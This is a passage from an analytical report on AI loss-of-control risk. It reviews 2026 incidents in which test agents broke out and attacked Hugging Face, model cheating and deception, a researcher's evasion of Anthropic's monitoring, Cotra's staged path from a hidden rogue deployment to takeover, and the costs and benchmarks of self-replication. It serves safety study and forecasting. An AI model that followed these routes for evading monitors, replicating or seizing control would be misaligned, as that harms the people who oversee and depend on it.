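These agents were willing to treat other people's property as a means to an end, which is a mild form of the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The published evidence does not show that any of them wanted to rule or to harm anyone. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model in its incidents was pursuing a goal of its own, and the motives that METR identified all stemmed from the test. Models have chosen to let someone die only in simulations, such as the one with the trapped executive.

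In 2022, Ajeya Cotra imagined a model that would rather control its scoring than earn its points. She later worked on METR's investigation and has since extrapolated from the incident to a possible takeover. The July agents fit the first part of her 2022 story well, but the model in that story goes on to seek control of the people who do the scoring, while the July agents targeted only a program.

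### Do weak safeguards and faulty tests explain it?

A publicity stunt to show off powerful models is hard to believe, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible and AISI has no product to sell. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected one.

A more serious objection is that the tests invited this behaviour. The testers instructed models to attack computers and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Many tasks were impossible, and in the Irregular tests the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also calculates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests,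 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

This explanation fits some of the events well. Anthropic's research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, so it may have done little worse than believe what its testers told it. The explanation fits the other events less well. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows that many understood this. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real company. In AISI's test, an error in the instructions made some tasks look impossible without going out of bounds, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI concludes that the error "does not fully explain the behaviours". No one had told Mythos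 5 to invent people and use them to pressure a volunteer.

Safeguards can also prevent an action without removing the tendency behind it. A 100-fold reduction is large, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Developers also run their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer protections than the public versions have. AISI identifies this internal use as a source of risk separate from deliberate misuse.

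However, the objection does show that the incidents are weak evidence about whether an AI can defeat competent safeguards while they are running, which a takeover would require. These agents got past a sandbox and a good deal of ordinary security, but they never faced the monitoring that OpenAI says would have caught them.

### What the research had shown before the incidents

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experimental evidence on loss of control for models released up to mid-2025. They selected 19 studies that bear on eight properties which, according to published threat models, would help an AI escape human control. They did not try to find every relevant study. Some studies bear on more than one property, so the review contains 25 assessments.

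Three authors independently rated each assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure, such as real deception rather than a memorised pattern. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property or only part of it. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The three rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

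If a study received even one "insufficient" score, Uuk and colleagues classed its evidence as speculative. Otherwise, if most of its scores were "reasonable", they rated the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's results. If most were "caution", they rated the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible. They then combined the studies of each property and estimated how the verdicts would change if the scorers were stricter or more generous.

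| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Learning the wrong goal from sound training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
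| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of it happening. Most of the studies found the property they tested for, but the verdict is weak because none of them scored "reasonable" on external validity. Anthropic's blackmail experiments, for example, count towards three of the properties, but their scenarios were contrived. In one of the two studies of reward hacking, models that had learned to cheat in simple ways later rewrote the program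 that calculated their reward. Further training did not eliminate this behaviour, but it happened in less than 1% of cases, and only after the researchers had trained the models on a series of tasks that were easier and easier to cheat on.

The only study with mostly "reasonable" scores found evidence against situational awareness. The sample probably overrepresents positive findings, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They also point out that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties, since they could not responsibly let a model deceive the public or spread across the internet.

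The summer's incidents supplied some of that evidence by accident, on real systems and without a staged crisis to provoke them. They considerably strengthen the case for agency and reward hacking, and Mythos 5's false identities do the same for strategic deception. The evidence on situational awareness is mixed. The July agents knew they were in a test and had read the paper about it, but they were wrong about the scorer, and Mythos 5 was wrong about whether the internet was real. The incidents don't resolve the disagreement about autonomous replication between the two studies in the review, one of which found that models could copy themselves while the other found that they still lacked important skills.

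## Could a takeover begin inside the company that built the system?

Many researchers now expect that a takeover, if one happened, would start inside an AI company. The company has the model's weights, a huge number of chips and the work on the next model. An AI that escaped would give up most of this, which is why Agent-4 in *AI 2027* stays with its developer.

AI agents already do much of the work at these companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects as they had in 2021–2024, according to figures that METR (2026) analysed. An agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start new jobs on the company's computers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Copying the weights is harder, because two people have to approve access to them at Anthropic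 and OpenAI.

By May 2026, California, New York and the European Union had passed transparency laws, but these applied only once a company offered a model to the public. They therefore did not cover the months when a company uses a new model only internally.

In a rogue deployment, agents run without human knowledge or permission. Agents inside the company could create one without stealing anything, by starting extra copies of a model that the company's computers already run and giving those copies their own instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't quite fit the definition, because OpenAI had launched them with a task and a computing budget, even though it didn't know what they were doing.

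### METR's study of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine this risk between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* divides the question into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

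The evidence on motive came mostly from cheating. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible. In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for it had no credit left. Opus 4.6 reasoned that the scorer would check only the output, so it found a free model online and used that instead.

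Agents usually have limited computing power, and more of it would help them finish their tasks. An agent could therefore have a reason to start a rogue deployment even if it only wanted to pass a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

As for means, the best agents completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. They did much worse when they couldn't quickly check whether an attempt had worked and try again. 80,000 Hours cites a test in which Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four runs.

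To study opportunity, the METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a hostile Claude. He got past the company's monitoring with modest effort, and Anthropic patched weaknesses as he found them. He also wrote down 16 strategies that would work against the monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

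Rein concluded that Anthropic might well miss any single rogue action. But a model would have to take many actions to achieve anything important, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most. Even this estimate may overstate what a model could do, because Rein planned in private. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes. On hard tasks, the models METR tested planned in written reasoning that the companies could read.

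METR concluded that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively looking for it, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The weaknesses Rein found might have let an agent run a deployment of only about one unmonitored copy of a leading model.

Any company in the study could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and the companies could redact confidential details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. Only Anthropic had let a METR researcher test its monitoring from the inside, so the evidence on opportunity is thinner for the other three.

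METR expected that agents would be able to run much more robust deployments within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. On 5 December its home page listed a new test of OpenAI's monitoring but no second report, so the main finding was almost nine months old. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

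The events of July suggest that the finding about robustness is partly out of date. According to Hugging Face's technical report, the agents built a self-restarting fleet across 11 of the company's machines, so deleting individual processes would not have stopped it. But agents still lacked stealth, the weakness METR had found in March. When agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, they were so conspicuous that they set off an alert and OpenAI shut them down.

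### From a hidden deployment to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra helped lead METR's study of the four companies and later investigated the Hugging Face incident. In a personal essay published on 28 August 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company.

She was measuring from the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra thinks that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a hidden deployment running. In the essay and in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, she describes how this could lead to a takeover:

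1. Some agents gain the ability to launch others. They start 100 or 1,000, perhaps even 10,000, that no person knows about. At first, the new agents' job might simply be to help the original ones cheat on their tests.
2. The hidden agents weaken the security and monitoring that would reveal them.
3. The company trains new models every few weeks. The hidden agents recruit these models, either by contacting them or by tampering with the data they learn from.
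4. The company hands more and more of its research and operations to AI. The hidden agents gradually come to control the company and the design of its future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which puts the agents in a position to seize power by force.

Cotra's six-month estimate applies only to the first step. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment. On the podcast she said that they might already have this ability, or that a dramatic improvement in security might delay it. She does not predict that agents will set up such a deployment by then, or that a takeover will follow within six months. Some readers thought she did, and two days later she expanded the essay in response to questions.

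The third step makes a foothold inside the company much more valuable than one outside, because every new model could make the hidden group more capable and harder to find. But the agents would need a way to make the new models loyal to them, and unlike Agent-4, they would have no official part in designing those models. In the *Emergent Misalignment* experiment, a small set of training examples did change a model's character, but the researchers controlled the training, and the model became openly hostile to people rather than secretly loyal to a group of agents.

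It is also unclear why agents that want to pass a test would go on to take over a company. Cotra answers that their aims could change. A group of hidden agents with no deadline would keep passing on ideas and instructions, and the ones that helped the group survive and grow would tend to last. Some of the July agents had already begun to collect whatever might be useful to the group. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a few days, which is too short to tell whether a group's aims would change this much. A group that existed only to beat a test might just as well lose its purpose when the test ended.

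### Objections to Cotra's argument

Some critics object to the word "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but obscures more important issues. In *Going rogue*, Häggström quotes a commentator named Buckley, who said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Häggström accepts that they did not replace their given objective with a new one, but finds it deeply misleading to say they did not go rogue.

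Cotra defends talking about an AI's goals with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that such talk is justified when it helps predict what a system will do. People talk about what Microsoft wants for the same reason. Her first step also doesn't require agents to have their own agenda, since a strong drive to pass a test could be enough. Buckley's point is stronger against the later steps, which require a group of agents to have a goal that lasts beyond the test.

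Another reader listed ways an AI might seize power, including a robot coup, biological weapons and nuclear threats, and argued that most would not be available within six months. Cotra had not claimed they would be, but the last step is the least detailed part of her argument, and it depends on governments having already handed a great deal to AI.

Others asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on computers with no connection to anything else. That would probably have prevented the July incident. It would be much harder to isolate the agents that carry out the company's research, because they need its code and chips to be useful.

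The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that nothing in the public record rules out that the July agents set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI, or even copied their weights out. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as doubting that they had, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". But a deployment that was trying to stay hidden would avoid causing visible damage, so the absence of damage is weak evidence. The agents' conspicuous behaviour on OpenAI's cluster is better evidence that they had no such plan.

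On the podcast, Cotra said the most comforting thing about the incident was that the agents barely thought about people. She doubts this will last. She thinks that if the paper the agents had read about their test had described human reviewers instead of an automated scorer, they would probably have put the same effort into fooling people. The same models also work as chatbots, so they know a good deal about how people think.

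Cotra is probably right that the agents' lack of interest in people was an accident of the test. But agents that try to deceive people may fail. When METR studied agents in the spring, those that tried to hide what they were doing often gave justifications that made no sense or drew attention to themselves. Investigators might still miss a more careful group. Cotra says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for her team, could have misled the team without anyone noticing, because AI models make so many ordinary mistakes that a deliberate one would not stand out.

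Cotra's 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and nobody knows whether the second half would be as easy as the first. A month later, she wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control or seize control themselves. Without such methods, her estimate is hard to defend, but also hard for companies to disprove.

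### Does faster research leave less time to react?

Cotra's third and fourth steps become more dangerous if AI improves faster than people can keep up. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and workforce, and held about 15 interviews. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

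| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next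 year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that only the internal models make this reading untenable.

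Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, considers it much more important than the Hugging Face incident. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher:

- AI progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If overall progress has doubled and computing power is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
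- Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computing power. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to √(work × experiments). With the same computing power for experiments, researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done (2² to 3²).
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up grows over time. She puts it at perhaps 10 times today.

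Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The figures for code suggest a smaller speed-up. METR calculates that eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. If coding used to be half of the job, the same kind of model gives a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Under Cotra's second step, methods would then improve about 1.7 times as fast (√2.8). If methods account for between half and two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This is close to METR's lower estimates, but the code figures are from the spring and leave out any help with work other than coding.

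If the pace of progress really has doubled, a warning that would once have come a year before a system gained a dangerous ability now comes six months before. Losing those six months is serious for anyone who needs to pass a law or redesign a company's security.

Doubling the speed of AI research matters less if the company catches a rogue deployment quickly. If Anthropic would find one within two weeks, as Rein's estimate suggests, its models would improve in that time by about as much as they used to in four weeks. Doubled speed matters far more if the deployment survives for months, because the hidden agents could then recruit several new models. Even two weeks would matter if research became much faster still. At the pace *AI 2027* imagines for September 2027, two weeks would bring two years' worth of algorithmic progress. Cotra agrees that slower progress would give people more chances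 to notice a hidden deployment, but she doubts that twice as long would necessarily be enough.

Researchers disagree about how far the acceleration will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Paul Christiano now thinks a takeover itself could come within 6 to 12 months, a much stronger claim than Cotra's. Mowshowitz (2026) reports Christiano's view in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but considers it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027.

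People outside the companies have even less time, because they learn about the acceleration late. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the same document that it had already passed that factor, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view in November, almost four months later.

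## Could a rogue system keep itself running outside its developer's control?

An AI system that left its developer would lose the advantages of staying inside the company, but the company could no longer monitor it. In rogue replication, its copies would have to pay for or seize their own computers. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an early version of this idea. It explains that once a system can multiply freely, anyone assessing the danger has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over several years. They could buy more computing power, run faster or train a more capable successor.

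In November 2024, METR set out the rogue replication threat model, which amounts to a chain of four conditions:

1. A model's weights get out of its developer's hands.
2. The copies obtain money and chips.
3. They obtain enough for the population to grow.
4. The authorities fail to find and remove them.

Getting a copy of its own weights may be the easiest part for a rogue system. It wouldn't have to steal them itself, because a human could, and METR deliberately left the ability to steal weights out of its 2023 threshold. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The most capable models would still have to escape or be stolen, but open-weight models have been catching up. In 2026, AISI found that one of them was 4 to 7 months behind the best models at cyberattack tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September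 2025.

### How many copies could an income support?

Whether a population can grow depends mostly on what its copies earn and what they cost to run. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, give recent rental prices. An A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, costs $1 to $2 an hour and can run Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. A larger Qwen model needs two newer H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. The number of copies is then:

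copies = yearly income ÷ (hourly cost × 8,760 hours)

At $1.50 an hour, a small copy costs $13,140 a year, so an income of $10 million a year would support about 760 small copies if they spent all of it on chips. At $6.50 an hour, a larger copy costs $56,940 a year, and the same income would support about 175. The incomes in the table are assumptions that only illustrate the scale.

| Yearly income | Copies of the small model | Copies of the larger model |
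|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 76 | 18 |
| $10 million | 761 | 176 |
| $100 million | 7,610 | 1,756 |

If the price of an A100 rose from $1 to $2 an hour, $10 million could support about 570 small copies instead of about 1,140. One copy of the weights can serve several agents at once, so there could be more agents than copies. Spending some of the money on things other than chips would reduce the number of agents.

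Growth is much more sensitive to earnings than the table suggests. A small copy costs about $36 a day. If each copy earned $40 a day and the group spent everything on chips, the population would grow by 11% a day and double in about a week. If each earned $32, it would shrink by 11% a day, and 97% of the copies would be gone within a month. Rapid growth could not last, because the copies would compete for the same customers or victims until their average earnings only just covered their costs. The total income available therefore limits the population.

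Researchers know least about how much a rogue system could earn. Claude Opus 4.7 made no money in its four-day test, which would leave it well short of covering its costs. A rogue system might earn more from crime than from legal work. Copies that stole computing power wouldn't need to pay for it, but the owners could cut them off once they noticed.

Other changes since 2024 would make it easier for a rogue system to keep itself running. Open-weight models have improved, and models have become much better at copying themselves. The research group Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 2 to 3 each year. At that rate, the same number of chips could run 4 to 9 times as many copies of an equally capable model after two years.

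### Tests of self-replication

AISI's 2025 benchmark RepliBench divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a success rate above 50% in 15 groups when it had ten attempts at each task.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate. The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, which may explain why models do well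 at obtaining money on RepliBench even though Opus 4.7 could not earn any in practice.

Xudong Pan and colleagues made stronger claims in 2024 and 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they argue that existing models can replicate themselves. In one test, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters made a working copy of itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine that would hold the copy. AISI and Pan's team therefore disagree less about the facts than it seems. Copying a model onto an available computer is fairly easy, while getting hold of the computer and keeping it are difficult.

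Air and colleagues, of the research organisation Palisade, extended the test by requiring a model to break into another machine by itself and then set up a working copy of a model there. The table shows how often each model succeeded, first excluding and then including the runs in which it refused the task.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
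| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can install another model, and only the Qwen models replicated themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction and spread from one machine to three others in turn. The four machines were on three continents, and the process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

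The break-ins were easy by real-world standards, because each target had one simple weakness and no other defences, and the models knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines that have suitable chips.

The models were also following instructions. Evidence that a model would replicate on its own initiative comes from more artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another study they cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a group of computers. These results don't contradict AISI's,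 because in both cases the researchers had given the models a reason to copy themselves.

Companies have made fewer commitments about autonomous replication as AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but has since removed it from the thresholds that require them. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

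### What computer worms suggest

The closest precedent for a self-replicating AI is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The Morris worm, which began to spread on 2 November 1988, infected thousands of computers within 24 hours, about a tenth of those on the internet. Its code was simple, and it succeeded because most computers then had little protection. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, better security has since made such attacks much harder, and states have carried out the recent major ones. GovAI expects that many other groups would launch worms if AI reduced the skill required.

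A worm keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before someone removes it. With a 33% success rate, a copy would need about three attempts on suitable machines to produce one successor. At 6%, the larger Qwen model's rate on the third machine in a chain, it would need about 17. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so a copy might have time for many attempts.

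But suitable machines are scarce. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful AI chips, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread worldwide in 2017, were a few hundred kilobytes each and needed none. An AI model's main advantage is that it can try something else when a defence stops it, while the Morris worm could only do what its author had programmed.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn of a more dangerous combination of worm and AI. They criticize earlier writers on loss of control for not specifying how a misaligned AI would turn its goals into large-scale damage. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's four phases, but less so of *AI 2027* or Clymer's story, which describe the steps in detail.

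Their own scenario doesn't require superintelligence. A state builds an agent to attack an enemy's electricity, fuel and water supplies, and deploys it before testing it fully because the state fears falling behind its rivals. The state may also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate after the country's leaders had died or lost contact. If the operators then lose control, the agent spreads copies of itself across many networks. The agent's destructive purpose comes from its military assignment, so the scenario doesn't depend on an AI developing such a purpose itself. The scenario therefore lies between misuse and the unintended scenario.

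Dubber and Lazar argue that specialised AI tools can already carry out almost every stage of a cyberattack. The weakest link is deciding what to do once inside, and they think a reliable system for planning the whole operation is plausible but not yet available. They also answer three objections:

- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** Computer networks follow well-defined rules, which makes them easier to navigate than a physical battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt at all.
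- **Large models are too conspicuous.** Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes of data from companies without timely detection, and an agent could install full copies only where there were enough resources.
- **Governments could ban such weapons.** A ban would be hard to verify, and stolen code spreads much more easily than nuclear material.

Dubber and Lazar's answer about size is the weakest, because running a large model for months gives defenders more chances to notice it than a single theft of data does. They also contrast software with rogue tanks and aircraft, which soon run out of fuel and ammunition, but an AI agent needs chips and electricity for as long as it runs. They acknowledge that spreading one model across distant machines would slow it down, and expect a workable version to lag behind existing capabilities by a few years. Their claim that superintelligence isn't necessary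 is more convincing, because even simple worms have done enormous damage. A worm can do that damage in a few days, however, so it doesn't have to keep itself running for years.

### What a lasting agent would need

A March 2026 study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents looks more closely at how such a system could keep itself running. It defines these as agents that could run an operation on the scale of ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million. The researchers expect states to build them first. They identify five things an agent would have to do to operate without human support, and incidents and tests since then offer some evidence on each.

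| What the agent must do | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set up and maintain its own computers | Qwen models copied themselves to poorly defended machines |
| Coordinate its copies | Hundreds of agents shared out work in July, but often duplicated it |
| Obtain money and chips | Agents found and used stolen credentials, but Opus 4.7 earned nothing |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Agents on OpenAI's research cluster set off an alert, and the company stopped them |
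| Adapt and improve | Agents changed tactics and shared discoveries, but there is no public case of rogue agents training a better model |

The researchers' rough guess was that such agents would become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They reached it by asking when AI would be able to complete, half of the time, a task that takes a human expert a month of work, or about 192 hours. They extended two trends:

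- **Software:** GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, and at seven months each this gives late 2028.
- **Cyberattacks:** In mid-2025 the best models could complete tasks of 1 hour and 20 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 7.2 doublings, and at eight months each this gives the second quarter of 2030.

Both trends now look too slow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time for cyberattack tasks since late 2024 at 4.7 months, down from 8, which would move the 2030 date up to spring 2028. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. Lyptus Research separately estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months, starting from tasks of about three hours in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive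 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that rate, six more doublings would take until about the end of 2028.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete 192-hour tasks in mid-2027, though the post also forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Requiring models to succeed 80% of the time would delay the date by about ten months, because GPT-5.2 could complete tasks of only 55 minutes at that success rate.

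So the same method now gives a range of roughly 2027 to 2028. This is a better guide to when agents will have the technical skills than to when they could survive on their own. The researchers point out that an agent would need all of the skills, so the slowest to develop would determine the date. Earning money and avoiding detection seem well behind hacking, and neither trend measures them directly.

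An earlier scenario based on *AI 2027* forecast that self-replicating rogue AIs would appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by November, with 70% of them working to generate income. No such population has been found. Running 100,000 copies of even the small Qwen model, each on its own rented A100, would cost about $1.3 billion a year.

The March researchers consider loss of control unlikely with early rogue agents, which would probably struggle to pay for themselves and soon stop running. A rogue agent would also have to keep pursuing the same goals and resist its operators' attempts to reprogram it or use a built-in kill switch. Even if it managed all this, steady pressure from the authorities might limit its copies to a nuisance, which the researchers compare to cockroaches. They worry more about an agent that could keep learning cheaply as it operated, or one protected by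 a weak or hostile government, though they call the idea of an agent dealing with governments highly speculative.

They also warn that agents might go from failing to sustain themselves to succeeding with little warning. For example, copies that earn $32 a day and cost $36 to run look like a failed experiment, but a model only 25% better at making money would earn $40, and its copies could double in number within a week.

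## Would control of computers give control of the physical world?

A rogue AI could run on thousands of machines and still be unable to replace a burnt-out transformer or hold a building against the police. To take over, it would have to control factories, farms, power stations and armies. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI does this by being intelligent enough to invent machines that nobody else could build. Holden Karnofsky thinks that a large number of AIs could be enough.

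### A large population of ordinary minds

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems might turn on people. He supposes that each system can do roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer, and that the systems cooperate against humanity. He argues they could win because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes vastly more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough computing power to run a huge number of copies.

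Researchers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The calculation is:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second to run one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would appear around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million copies

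That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. He adapted the inputs from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computation such a system might need.

This estimate uses the training computation only once, but the chips are still available after training ends. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, gives 100 days as a common length for training. If training had taken that long, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as they had electricity. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on each chip.

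### How the numbers look now

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although one commenter there thinks the largest ones probably used more.

The computing power needed to run a copy is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token (a piece of a word), and that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. At that speed, a copy would need about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second, much less than Karnofsky assumed.

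| Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | To run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
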